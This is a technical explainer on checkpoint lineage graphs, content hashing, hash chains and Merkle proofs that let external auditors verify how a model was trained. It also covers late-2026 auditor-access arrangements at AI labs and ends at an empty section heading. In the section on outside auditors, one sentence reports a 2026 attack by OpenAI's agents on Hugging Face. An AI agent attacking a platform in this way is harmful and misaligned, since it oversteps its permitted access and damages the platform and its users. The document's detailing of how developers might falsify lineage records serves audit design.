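# Checkpoint lineage graphs and hash chains that link model weights to training runs

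## What a checkpoint is and what a lineage graph records

A checkpoint lineage graph records how the saved states of a machine-learning model descend from one another. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the training software periodically saves the model's state as a checkpoint. The graph has a node for every checkpoint and a link for every operation that made one checkpoint from another. Someone who has the finished model can follow the links back to the random numbers from which training began. Cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, can make the record hard to alter.

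A lineage record is useful when someone outside the developer needs to know how a model was made. Suppose a company sells a model as a narrow tool for sorting invoices, and a contract or regulation forbids training such tools with agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards a model on tasks where it takes many actions towards a goal, often using other software. Testing the model gives some evidence of whether it was trained this way, but the tests may miss an ability that the model still has. A lineage record gives more direct evidence of the model's history.

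### What a checkpoint holds

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and a large language model has billions of them. At each training step, the software computes how the error on a batch of examples would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one continuous job that starts from a checkpoint or random weights and applies a stated procedure to stated data. Hardware fails during long runs, so the software periodically saves a checkpoint and resumes from the latest one after a crash.

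To resume as if nothing had happened, it needs more than the weights. Most large models train with an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) of the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients *g* and one of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The optimizer then moves the weight by η·m̂/√v̂, where η is the learning rate and the hats mark a correction for the averages having started at zero. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, nine-tenths of the old average carries over into each new step. A run restarted from the weights alone has to set both averages back to zero. Its first step then reduces to η·g/|g|, so every weight moves by the full learning rate whether its gradient is large or small. The uninterrupted run would have taken a different step, usually a smaller one, so the two runs diverge.

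The checkpoint also needs the step count, because the learning rate normally follows a schedule. It needs the position in the data, so that the resumed run doesn't repeat or skip examples, and the state of the random-number generators, which govern shuffling and, in reinforcement learning, the sampling of the model's own answers. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking that someone really carried out a claimed training run, saves the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random alterations applied to training examples, and the indices of the batches used. The checkpoints in *AcroMELD* (2026), a project that trains a model to recover fillable fields in PDF forms, also include the state of the learning-rate scheduler, the mixed-precision arithmetic, and the early-stopping rule. Developers who release a model usually publish only the weights, so a recipient can run the model or train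 it further but cannot continue the original run exactly.

Even a full checkpoint may not give an exact restart. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls training inherently non-reproducible because graphics processors add the same numbers in varying order, rounding makes the sums differ slightly, and the differences compound over millions of steps. This is too strong as a general statement, since *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports a replay of the very beginning of training for a 100-million-parameter model that matched to the last bit on the same hardware. That small run does not settle whether an exact replay is possible across thousands of processors, but it shows that the variation comes from how people set up training.

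### Hashes, collisions and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of one weight gives an unrecognisably different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash. An auditor with a 32-byte hash can therefore check whether a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes is the one a developer described earlier. File names and labels are much weaker evidence. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how a model's internal representations develop, used public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and hashed each file before use. One widely copied series failed the check because its files were copies of those in a sister series trained on deduplicated data, so anyone who relied on the labels to compare the two series would have compared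 a model with itself.

Because a hash is shorter than the file, some different files must share the same hash. Such a pair is called a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. Finding one for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A developer who could find collisions might prepare two sets of weights with the same hash, register the harmless set and release the other. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. Confidence in it rests on failed attempts to break it, and researchers did break the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. In early December 2026, the White House repeated the US government's assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The reported wording does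 not mention hash functions.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the data (in practice, from its hash), and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data and the key. A valid signature on a lineage record shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since. The contents may still be false, and a developer can later sign a second, different record.

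### The graph and its links

Cesarano and Monperrus define the lineage graph of an AI system broadly, with every dataset, set of weights or other lasting file as a node and every transformation as a link. A narrower graph is enough for a question about training history. Its nodes are checkpoints, and each link includes details of the data, code and settings used in that transformation. Links run from parent to child, and the graph has no cycles because no checkpoint can be its own ancestor.

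| Kind of link | Parents | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of training | One checkpoint, or a fresh initialisation | Many small steps, driven by examples or by reward |
| Merge | Two or more checkpoints | Arithmetic such as averaging, without training |
| Quantisation | One checkpoint | Rounding to fewer bits, to make the model cheaper to run |
| Format conversion | One checkpoint | Same values in a new file layout, hence a new hash |
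| Re-initialisation | One checkpoint | Fresh random values replace some or all of them |

A tree that gives each checkpoint only one parent cannot represent a merge. If a developer averages checkpoints A and B, each weight in the result is ½a + ½b, where a and b are the corresponding weights in A and B. Because the result depends on both parents, the new node needs a link from each, and a search of its history has to follow both.

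Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", is harder to place. Cesarano and Monperrus count the teacher as a parent of the student, but a graph restricted to the descent of weights would omit the connection because no weights pass from teacher to student. A careful record would include it as a separate type of link, and whether that link counts would depend on the contract or regulation.

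*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training for the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware, describes a working system that keeps such records. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning each write a manifest of settings and lineage. When software converts the resulting weights for release, it writes another manifest that names the source run, the checkpoint directory and iteration, and the earlier pretraining lineage. A deployment manifest then links the weights to the address where users reach the model. Evaluation, the last step, accepts a reference to the deployment manifest but does not require one. Without the reference, the tests still run, but nobody can automatically trace the scores to particular weights. The checkpoint directory and iteration also identify a location in a file system, and the files there can change.

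### An example, and the auditor's question

A hypothetical developer has carried out three training runs. Run P is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It starts from random weights and produces 1,000 checkpoints. Run S is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of good answers. It starts from P's last checkpoint and produces 20. Run R is reinforcement learning with tools. It starts from S's last checkpoint and produces 50. The developer releases a model, M, and declares that M is S's last checkpoint.

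```
random weights → P1 → … → P1000 → S1 → … → S20 → R1 → … → R50

declared:  M = S20
```

The auditor wants to know whether any path from the start to M passes through a forbidden kind of run, here agentic reinforcement learning. Given the graph, this is trivial to check with a program that starts at M and follows the links back to its parents, then their parents, until none remain, checking the kind of every link. If the declaration is true, the program crosses 1,020 links (1,000 in P and 20 in S) and finds none of the forbidden kind.

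The direction of links matters in this search. Run R appears in the developer's graph and begins at S20, but its checkpoints are descendants of S20, so R's existence doesn't count against M. If M is really R50, the same program crosses 50 forbidden links. If M is the average of S20 and R50, the answer is still yes, even though only one of the two paths to M contains forbidden links.

Deciding a link's kind also takes some judgement. A run that rewards single answers, each with one calculator call, is a borderline case of "agentic" training, and a developer has an interest in how such runs are classified. An auditor would do better to inspect the run's code and settings than to accept its label.

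### Integrity, faithfulness and completeness

Searching the graph is easy, so nearly all the difficulty is in knowing whether it is correct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules. The confidence a lineage record gives depends on which of three properties an auditor can establish.

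Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since it was made. The developer in the example would violate it by listing R among M's ancestors in March and then deleting those entries in June, before the audit. Hashes and signatures address this directly. In *AcroMELD*, every checkpoint records a fingerprint of the data index, settings and code behind it, which prevents a reported checkpoint from diverging from its registered origins. *AcroMELD* rightly notes that this does not make the experiment itself correct.

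Faithfulness means that running the recorded procedure produces the recorded result. Suppose the developer carries out R, saves R50 under the name S20, then hashes and signs the file. The record is false, even though its integrity is intact. More generally, Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a hash authenticates a file but not the process that produced it, so an intruder in a training cluster could create a sabotaged checkpoint with valid signed provenance. Testing faithfulness requires checking some of the computation itself. *SciCheck*, for instance, restores a recorded starting checkpoint, reruns the recorded steps and measures how far the result is from the recorded end checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during that stretch of training.

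A record is complete if it includes everything that contributed to the model. Suppose an unlisted agentic model wrote the worked examples for run S. The record is still faithful, because anyone who repeats S on those examples gets S20, and nobody has tampered with it. But it omits the source of much of what M learned. Completeness is the hardest property to establish, because checking the existing entries does not reveal a missing one.

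### Outside auditors in late 2026

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Apollo sells evaluations and has an interest in wider access, but its argument also applies to lineage, because a single checkpoint is only one node in the graph.

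SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Some access has already begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo's part is a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*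 (2026).

OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give assessors checkpoints, source code and training data according to the needs of each evaluation. METR may sample checkpoints from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Assessors can use these materials to test the faithfulness of a link, but the materials are less useful for testing completeness, since an evaluator who samples from one agreed run cannot tell from it what other runs exist. Talking to staff might fill that gap, and Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read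 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The evidence evaluators see may also stay private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This may be less of a problem for lineage records, because a company can publish a checkpoint's hash without revealing the weights.

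None of the dated commitments under the accord mentions checkpoint lineage, and OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. The existing frameworks closest in purpose are SLSA and in-toto, which cover signed statements about how software was built. Cesarano and Monperrus judge that neither can represent AI lineage, because both assume deterministic steps with a single parent. This is slightly overstated, since both formats let a statement list several inputs and so could name both parents of a merge. The larger gap they identify is that no convention specifies what each company must attest, in what detail and to whom. They doubt that companies will fill this gap voluntarily, given trade secrets, data licences and fear of liability, and expect that regulation or contracts will have to make them. They also say that nobody can reconstruct a training history after the fact,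 so an auditor who arrives in January can examine only the records the company was already keeping.

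## Identifying a checkpoint by the hash of its contents

Each entry in a lineage record needs a name that will still identify its checkpoint years later. A careful record therefore uses a content address, which is a hash of the checkpoint's own bytes, instead of a file path. XET, the storage system behind Hugging Face, uses content addresses to locate all the data it stores. *XET* (Denis, 2025) specifies the system in enough detail for others to write compatible software, and Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* gives the same chunk sizes.

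### How XET computes a file's hash

XET first cuts a file into chunks at points determined by the file's content. Fixed-length chunks would be simpler, but inserting a few bytes near the start would shift every later chunk and change its hash. In an example from Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, adding one word near the end of a short sentence changes three of the eight fixed-length chunks, but only one of four when the content determines the cuts.

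To find those cuts, the software keeps a rolling hash, a 64-bit number *h* that it updates with each byte *b* it reads:

h ← 2h + T[b]  (mod 2⁶⁴)

T is a fixed table of 256 large numbers. Doubling *h* shifts the contribution of each earlier byte one bit to the left, so after 64 more steps that contribution is gone, and *h* depends only on the last 64 bytes. A chunk ends when the top 16 bits of *h* are all zero. This happens by chance about once in 2¹⁶ bytes, which gives the target size of 64 KiB. The software never ends a chunk before 8 KiB and always ends it by 128 KiB. On random-looking data, these rules produce an average chunk of about 62 KiB. After an insertion, the cuts soon fall at the same places in the content as before, so later chunks keep their hashes.

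The rolling hash is not secure, since anyone can construct bytes that produce a chosen *h*. XET therefore hashes each chunk again with BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash function, used here with a 32-byte output. It then combines the chunk hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each parent is the hash of its children. Most Merkle trees group hashes in pairs, but XET puts between two and nine in a group. Once a group has two members, it closes as soon as the latest hash, read as a number, is divisible by four. Like the cuts between chunks, the grouping depends on content, so that one extra chunk does not rearrange the whole tree. For each group, XET writes out the children's hashes and sizes as text and hashes that text to get the parent. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains, then hashes the root once more to get the file's hash.

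BLAKE3 accepts a key as a second input, and XET uses different public keys for chunks, groups and the final step. A group's text is itself a short string of bytes, so without separate keys, a chunk containing that text would have the same hash as the group, and someone could substitute one for the other.

The uploader's software packs new chunks into containers of up to 64 MiB and sends them to the server, along with a list of which chunks make up each file. A file's hash depends on its chunks and stays the same however the software packs them.

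According to Denis's specification, XET allows for more than one combination of chunking rule and hash function, but its containers do not record which combination produced them, so a lineage record should. The usual printed form of an XET hash also reverses the bytes within each group of eight, so an auditor who compares it directly with the raw bytes will see a mismatch even when the hashes are the same.

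### Proving that a chunk belongs to an 810 GB checkpoint

A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 810 GB. Splitting it into 64 KiB chunks gives about 12.4 million chunks. Their hashes take up almost 400 MB, but the root hash is 32 bytes regardless of the model's size.

A developer who has published the root can later show that one chunk belongs to the checkpoint without handing over the rest. In a binary tree, the developer supplies the chunk and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor hashes the chunk, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this up the tree, then checks whether the final hash equals the published root. A tree with 12.4 million chunks has 24 levels, because 12.4 million lies between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so the proof needs 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

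The proof grows very slowly with the size of the checkpoint. Adding the optimizer's two running averages, at four bytes each per weight, brings the example to 4.05 TB, and the proof then needs 26 hashes. XET's own tree would need roughly 50 because, although it has only about 11 levels, the auditor needs the hashes of all the other members of the group at each level. A plain binary tree is the better choice for a lineage record, which needs to support proofs more than it needs to save disk space.

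### Hashing files, chunks or tensors

Git LFS extends the version-control system Git to handle large files. It gives each file a single hash, and if one byte changes, it stores the whole file again. Hugging Face recommends a limit of 200 GB per file, so the 810 GB checkpoint would need at least five files and as many hashes to identify it.

Hugging Face says that XET's chunks greatly reduce uploads when a checkpoint is updated, because only the changed chunks need uploading. This works when training has left some layers unchanged, but much less well when it has changed every layer. A 64 KiB chunk holds 32,768 two-byte weights. Even if 99.99% of the saved weights stayed exactly the same, with the changes scattered at random, only about 4% of the chunks would be unchanged. Successive checkpoints of run P in the example would share few chunks.

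A model's weights are stored as named arrays called tensors, such as the matrix for one part of one layer, and some newer systems hash each tensor separately. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, later known as ZipLLM, in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*. They object to chunking partly because the cuts ignore tensor boundaries and partly because it is slow. They estimate that content-defined chunking runs at 50 to 100 MB per second. At that speed, one stream would take between two and five hours to process 810 GB.

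ZipLLM stores each distinct tensor once. For tensors that are similar but not identical, it compares a fine-tuned model with its base bit by bit and stores only a compressed record of which bits differ. Together, these two steps reduced storage for 1,742 models by 49.5%. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a comparison tensor separately for each tensor, from any model in the collection. For 2,890 models, storing identical tensors once reduced the total from 44.86 TB to 40.11 TB. TensorDex then removed 70.5% of what remained, compared with 53.4% for ZipLLM.

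Only the first of those savings, about 11%, comes from equal hashes. The second is far larger and comes from tensors that are nearly the same but have unrelated hashes. Comparing hashes alone therefore misses most of the similarity among published models.

TensorDex's storage links are not lineage links either. The system links each tensor to whichever one gives the best compression, partly because many model pages don't list a parent, and the best matches for four tensors of one Qwen model were in four different models. Its hash function, xxHash128, is also unsuitable for an audit because it isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately giving two tensors the same hash. It is fast, and two tensors are very unlikely to share a hash by accident (about one chance in 10²⁷ for this collection). A 32-byte cryptographic hash for each of the 741,689 distinct tensors would take about 24 MB in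 total, so the drawback of using one is computing time, not space.

### When the same weights have different hashes

The main weakness of a content address is that it identifies bytes rather than the weights an auditor cares about. Suppose the developer's checkpoint S20 holds 32-bit numbers, and the released model M holds the same weights rounded to 16 bits and split into files for download. None of M's file hashes will match S20's, although the developer's declaration is true in every sense that matters to the auditor. The hashes would also fail to match if M were really R50, so the mismatch can't show the auditor whether the declaration is true.

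How much of the match survives depends on the change and on what the software hashes:

| Change | Whole-file hash | XET chunk hashes | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text in the file header | Changes | The first few change | All stay the same |
| Different split into files | Changes | Most stay the same | All stay the same |
| Tensors in another order | Changes | Most stay the same, in a new order | All stay the same |
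| 16-bit numbers rewritten as 32-bit | Changes | All change | All change |
| One bit of one weight | Changes | Usually one changes | One changes |
| Further training of every layer | Changes | Nearly all change | Nearly all change |

Tensor hashes remove the first three problems. To make them into a name for the whole checkpoint, developer and auditor need a canonical recipe, one that always gives the same result for the same weights. For each tensor the recipe could compute

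t = H(name, shape, number format, values)

and then sort the results by tensor name and build a binary Merkle tree over them. The shape belongs in the hash because the same 16 numbers can fill a 2 × 8 matrix or a 4 × 4 one. The recipe also has to fix the byte order and mark where each field ends, since otherwise two different tensors could feed the same string of bytes to H. A training checkpoint then needs two hashes, one of the weights, for comparison with a released model, and one of the complete saved state, for anyone who wants to resume the run.

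A canonical hash cannot absorb a change in the numbers themselves. Nor can it absorb the rearrangements that are common when weights move between software libraries, such as joining three matrices into one. The developer should declare each of these as a link of its own in the lineage graph:

```
parent      canonical hash of S20 (32-bit)
operation   round to 16-bit, nearest value, ties to even
code        hash of the conversion script
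child       canonical hash of M
```

The auditor checks that the parent's hash is right, runs the script on the parent and hashes the output. If the result equals M's hash, the link is sound. This takes minutes or hours, whereas repeating a stretch of training could take weeks, so there is little excuse for leaving a conversion link unchecked. The auditor needs access to S20 in its original format, so the developer must have kept it.

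Nobody can rebuild S20 from M, because rounding discards information. BF16 and FP32, the dominant number formats on Hugging Face, both have 8-bit exponents, as Wang and colleagues note, and BF16 is FP32 without the last 16 bits. Converting BF16 to FP32 appends zeros and loses nothing, but converting FP32 to BF16 rounds values near 1 to multiples of 1/128, so 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1.

Quantisation rounds more coarsely. A simple version picks a scale *s* for a block of weights and stores round(w/s), so with *s* = 0.01 the weights 0.0228 and 0.0234 both become 2. Two checkpoints could in principle round to the same quantised model, but with hundreds of billions of weights they would have to be almost identical already. Some methods pose a more practical difficulty because they choose their scales by running the model on sample text. The link then has to include the text and the software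 version, and small differences between processors may still change how a few values round. If they do, the hashes will differ, and the auditor will have to check how many values disagree and by how much.

A dishonest developer could also hide training inside a conversion. A script could start from S20, add a stored file containing the difference between R50 and S20, and round the result. The output would match R50 exactly and pass the hash check. The auditor therefore has to read the script and check its inputs, because a real format conversion does not need a second file the size of the model.

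### Hashing weights on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing 810 GB would take about 40 minutes, and hashing all 1,070 checkpoints in the example would take about a month if each were that size.

Sentry hashes a model's weights in the memory of the GPU that trains and runs the model. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU baseline, with the largest speedup for GPT2-XL using the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30 times, because CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Part of the speedup comes from the Merkle tree rather than the GPU, because the baseline hashed the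 model as one long sequence, while a Merkle tree would let a CPU share the work among its cores too.

Sentry offers three ways to arrange the work:

- **Coalesced** hashing copies all layers into one stretch of memory first, which doubles the memory needed (8.6 GB extra for GPT2-XL).
- **In-place** hashing reads the layers where they are, needs 54 MB extra, and was usually the fastest.
- **Per-layer** hashing also needs 54 MB and was usually the slowest, but it returns a hash for every layer as well as one for the model.

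Per-layer hashing is the method that suits a lineage record because it shows which layers a fine-tuning run left unchanged. The added signing time is negligible. Signing a single hash took 9 milliseconds, and signing the hashes of all 932 layers of the image model ResNet152 together took 38 milliseconds.

Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes on four types of Nvidia GPU, which matters if an auditor's hardware differs from the developer's. The hash still depends on the order in which the software lists the layers, and the three arrangements group the blocks differently, so they will generally produce different hashes for the same model. A record would have to specify both the layer order and the arrangement. Sentry also supports a "lattice" hash, which adds up the block hashes and so is quick to update when one layer changes. Adding is riskier than chaining because an attacker who can vary many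 blocks at once can search for a combination with the same total, and Sentry's 64-byte total is short for a hash of this type. The Merkle version with SHA-256 is safer for an audit.

The largest model in these tests is about a hundredth the size of the 810 GB example and fits on a single GPU. Sentry's method should extend to larger models, since each GPU can hash the part it holds, but the published speeds do not cover them. Sentry also assumes that whoever signs the model is honest, so it protects against tampering with the weights on a disk, in transit or at a model hub, but not against a developer who mislabels a checkpoint.

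### How long a hash can be trusted

Every use of a hash above assumes that the developer cannot produce two checkpoints with the same hash. SHA-256 scrambles each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress in attacking it by how many steps an attack can handle. The best collision attack reached 31 steps in 2013, and that record stood for more than a decade. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended it to 37 in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. These attacks are partly theoretical, meaning that they beat brute force on paper but may need far too much computation to run. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported a collision that researchers could compute, and described the result as far from a threat to the full function. The remaining 27 steps are a wide margin, though a smaller one than a year ago.

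AI systems have made the outlook for cryptography less predictable. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The joint statement does not name any algorithm or mention hash functions, and it says the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had earlier described attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES. Those attacks affected no system in use.

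If collisions became feasible, a hash that the developer had registered beforehand would still be good evidence, as long as the auditor could be sure of the registration date. Finding a second checkpoint that matches an existing hash is much harder than preparing two matching checkpoints together. Even for MD5, whose collisions now take seconds to produce, nobody can find such a second match in practice.

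A Merkle tree gives some further protection. Practical collisions in MD5 and SHA-1 work by inserting specially constructed bytes. With a single hash over a whole file, one such insertion near the end could be enough to make S20 and R50 match. With a tree over chunks, the developer would need either millions of separate collisions, because the two models differ in nearly every chunk, or one collision between groups of hashes, whose contents nobody can choose freely.

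The easiest precaution is to record two hashes of each checkpoint from unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA3, so that a cheater would need two checkpoints that collide under both functions. A developer can also add a new hash later, while the old function is still secure, but only for checkpoints that still exist. Keeping the weights of all 1,070 checkpoints in the example would take about 870 TB.

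## Linking a run's checkpoints with hash chains and Merkle trees

A content address identifies a checkpoint but does not show where it came from. An auditor who has the hashes of S19 and S20 can recognise both files but cannot tell whether one descends from the other. A hash chain records this order by including the hash of the previous record in each checkpoint's record, so the last hash depends on every earlier entry.

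### What goes into an entry

A workable entry has six fields, each of them a 32-byte hash:

```
p   the previous entry
w   the weights (their content address)
o   the rest of the saved state: optimizer, data position, random numbers
d   the batches used since the previous checkpoint, in order (a Merkle root)
c   the configuration: run name, checkpoint number, kind of training,
    loss or reward, learning-rate schedule, number of steps
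v   the code, including the versions of its libraries
```

The developer joins the fields end to end (written ‖) and hashes the result:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ wₜ ‖ oₜ ‖ dₜ ‖ cₜ ‖ vₜ)

Because every field has the same fixed length, nobody can move a byte from one field into the next and get the same input. The chain begins with a genesis record, which fixes the initial weights or the random seed and has no predecessor. Run S doesn't need its own genesis record because S1's first field is the hash of P1000's entry.

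Each entry takes up 192 bytes, so all 1,070 entries in the example take up about 205 KB. The batches, settings and code behind the hashes take up much more space, but the developer needs to keep them because an auditor can't inspect a deleted batch using only its hash.

Each field closes off a different way of cheating:

| Field left out | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|
| Previous entry | The order. The developer can drop, insert or rearrange entries without disturbing the rest. |
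| Weights | The connection to an actual model. The same record could accompany S20 or R50. |
| Optimizer and other state | A fixed starting point for repeating the training. |
| Data | Evidence of what the model learned from. The developer could show harmless examples after using others. |
| Configuration | Evidence of the kind of training. The same examples could serve for imitation or as tasks with a reward. |
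| Code | The meaning of the settings. A setting labelled "supervised" could switch on a reward. |

A checkpoint's hash should cover the optimizer state, even though developers rarely release it. Otherwise, a developer could choose Adam's running averages afterwards, picking values that move the weights almost anywhere in a single step, whatever the gradient. A verifier who repeated that step would then confirm a false link. *Training Witnesses*, which records every step, hashes the optimizer state so that a verifier can check that each step starts with the state the previous step ended with.

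Published formats often leave fields out. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training ledger for markets in training data. Each entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, the model's validation scores and a commitment to the weights, but no optimizer state, configuration or code version. The ledger's dataset commitment covers document IDs, not the documents' contents, so unless the IDs are hashes of the text, a seller could rewrite a document and keep its ID. The prototype's model has only 256 features.

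Xu and colleagues add a random number to the weights before hashing them, a detail of their ledger worth copying. A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Nobody will guess 405 billion weights, but an outsider could try every plausible combination of settings until one matched the configuration hash. Adding a long random value to the settings before hashing prevents this, as long as the developer shows that value only to the auditor.

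The developer should write each entry while the run is in progress. Hashing need not slow training much, since the GPUs can do most of it, as in Sentry and in AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026).

### Changing one entry of run S

Suppose the developer finishes run S and later wants to hide some of the examples that went into S2, so it replaces the data field in S2's entry. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

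| Entry | Previous hash it contains | Its own hash | Its own hash after the edit and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 90d2 (from P1000) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| S2 | 7c1e | a904 | 5be2 |
| S3 | a904 | 31df | c870 |
| S4 | 31df | e66b | 0f93 |

An auditor who recomputes S2's hash now gets 5be2, but S3 still contains a904. The developer can fix this mismatch by writing 5be2 into S3, but that changes S3's own hash to c870, so the developer then has to update S4 and every later entry through S20. An auditor who already has S20's original hash will find that the new one doesn't match it.

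The edit is therefore detectable only if someone kept an old hash. An auditor who kept only S20's hash can tell from the mismatch that something changed, but not where. With all 20 hashes, the auditor can also see that S2 is the first entry that doesn't match.

### Proving that a checkpoint belongs to run P

To confirm from the chain alone that P5 belongs to run P, an auditor has to recompute every hash from P5 to P1000, which requires another 995 entries, or 191 KB. A Merkle tree with the entries as its leaves gives a much shorter proof.

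Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a suitable tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites:

leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)  and  parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here 0 and 1 are single bytes that prevent anyone from passing off a parent as a leaf, as XET's separate keys do for chunks and groups. When the number of leaves isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total, and the same rule applies within each branch. The 1,000 checkpoints of run P split into 512 and 488, and the 488 split into 256 and 232.

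To prove that P1 is in the tree, the developer supplies P1's entry and the hashes that cover these ten groups:

```
P2        P3–P4      P5–P8       P9–P16      P17–P32
P33–P64   P65–P128   P129–P256   P257–P512   P513–P1000
```

The auditor combines them in that order with the hash of P1's entry, as in the proof for a single chunk, and compares the result with the root that the developer published earlier. The ten hashes are 32 bytes each, for a total of 320 bytes. Every checkpoint up to P992 needs ten hashes, while the last eight checkpoints need only eight hashes each because they are in a small branch of their own.

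Saving 191 KB would hardly justify adding a Merkle tree to the hash chain, but the saving is much larger if the developer records every training step. With a million entries, checking an early one against the end of the chain requires about 192 MB of data, while a Merkle proof requires 20 hashes.

The tree also allows what Laurie and colleagues call a consistency proof, which shows that an earlier version of a log is the beginning of the current one. Suppose the developer published a root after 512 checkpoints and another after all 1,000. The old root is the hash of the new tree's left branch, so the developer needs to supply only the hash of the right branch. The auditor hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the new root. If the earlier root had covered 600 checkpoints, the proof would need eight hashes. If the developer had changed P300 between the two publications,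 it could not produce a valid proof without finding a hash collision.

When a level of their tree has an odd number of nodes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one. Under that rule, a list of run P's 1,000 checkpoints has the same root as a list of 1,008 that repeats the last eight. Laurie and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by splitting the list at powers of two. Whichever rule is used, a record should state both the root and the number of leaves.

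### Forks and merges

The formula above allows one parent per entry, but a merge needs more than one. Git solves the same problem for source code. Each commit, or saved version of a project, contains the hash of the project's files and the hashes of the commits directly before it. A commit can have any number of parents, including none, according to the AOSA Book, a collection of essays on the design of open-source software.

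A lineage entry can work in the same way if it begins with the number of parents, *k*:

h = H(k ‖ p₁ ‖ … ‖ pₖ ‖ w ‖ o ‖ d ‖ c ‖ v)

The genesis record has *k* = 0 and an ordinary checkpoint has *k* = 1. If the developer averages S20 and R50, the entry for the result has *k* = 2 and contains both their hashes. The entry's data and optimizer fields are hashes of an empty file, because a merge uses neither. The configuration contains the two coefficients, ½ and ½, and the code field covers the merging script. The parents must be listed in the same order as the coefficients, since ¼ of S20 plus ¾ of R50 is a different model from ¾ of S20 plus ¼ of R50.

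A fork needs no special entry. Suppose the developer starts run R from S20, dislikes the result and starts again from S20 with a different reward. The first entry of each attempt contains S20's hash as its parent, and S20's entry stays the same. That entry couldn't have listed its children, because they didn't exist when the developer computed its hash. For the same reason, the hashes rule out cycles in the graph.

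An auditor can therefore follow the hashes backwards but not forwards, and will find no trace of R when starting from S20. This doesn't affect the search for M's ancestors, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to see every branch.

The developer can also cover the branches by putting the entries of all its runs into a single Merkle tree, in the order it writes them. The tree's root then covers P, S, both attempts at R and any merges. A proof that R50 is in this tree shows only that the developer recorded it. The auditor still has to follow the parent hashes to find out whether R50 is an ancestor of M.

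Git's structure suits lineage records better than its defaults do. Its documentation describes hashing with SHA-1, which is no longer secure. The name and time in a commit also come from the user's computer, so the user can enter any date.

### Berghoff's hash tree for a training run

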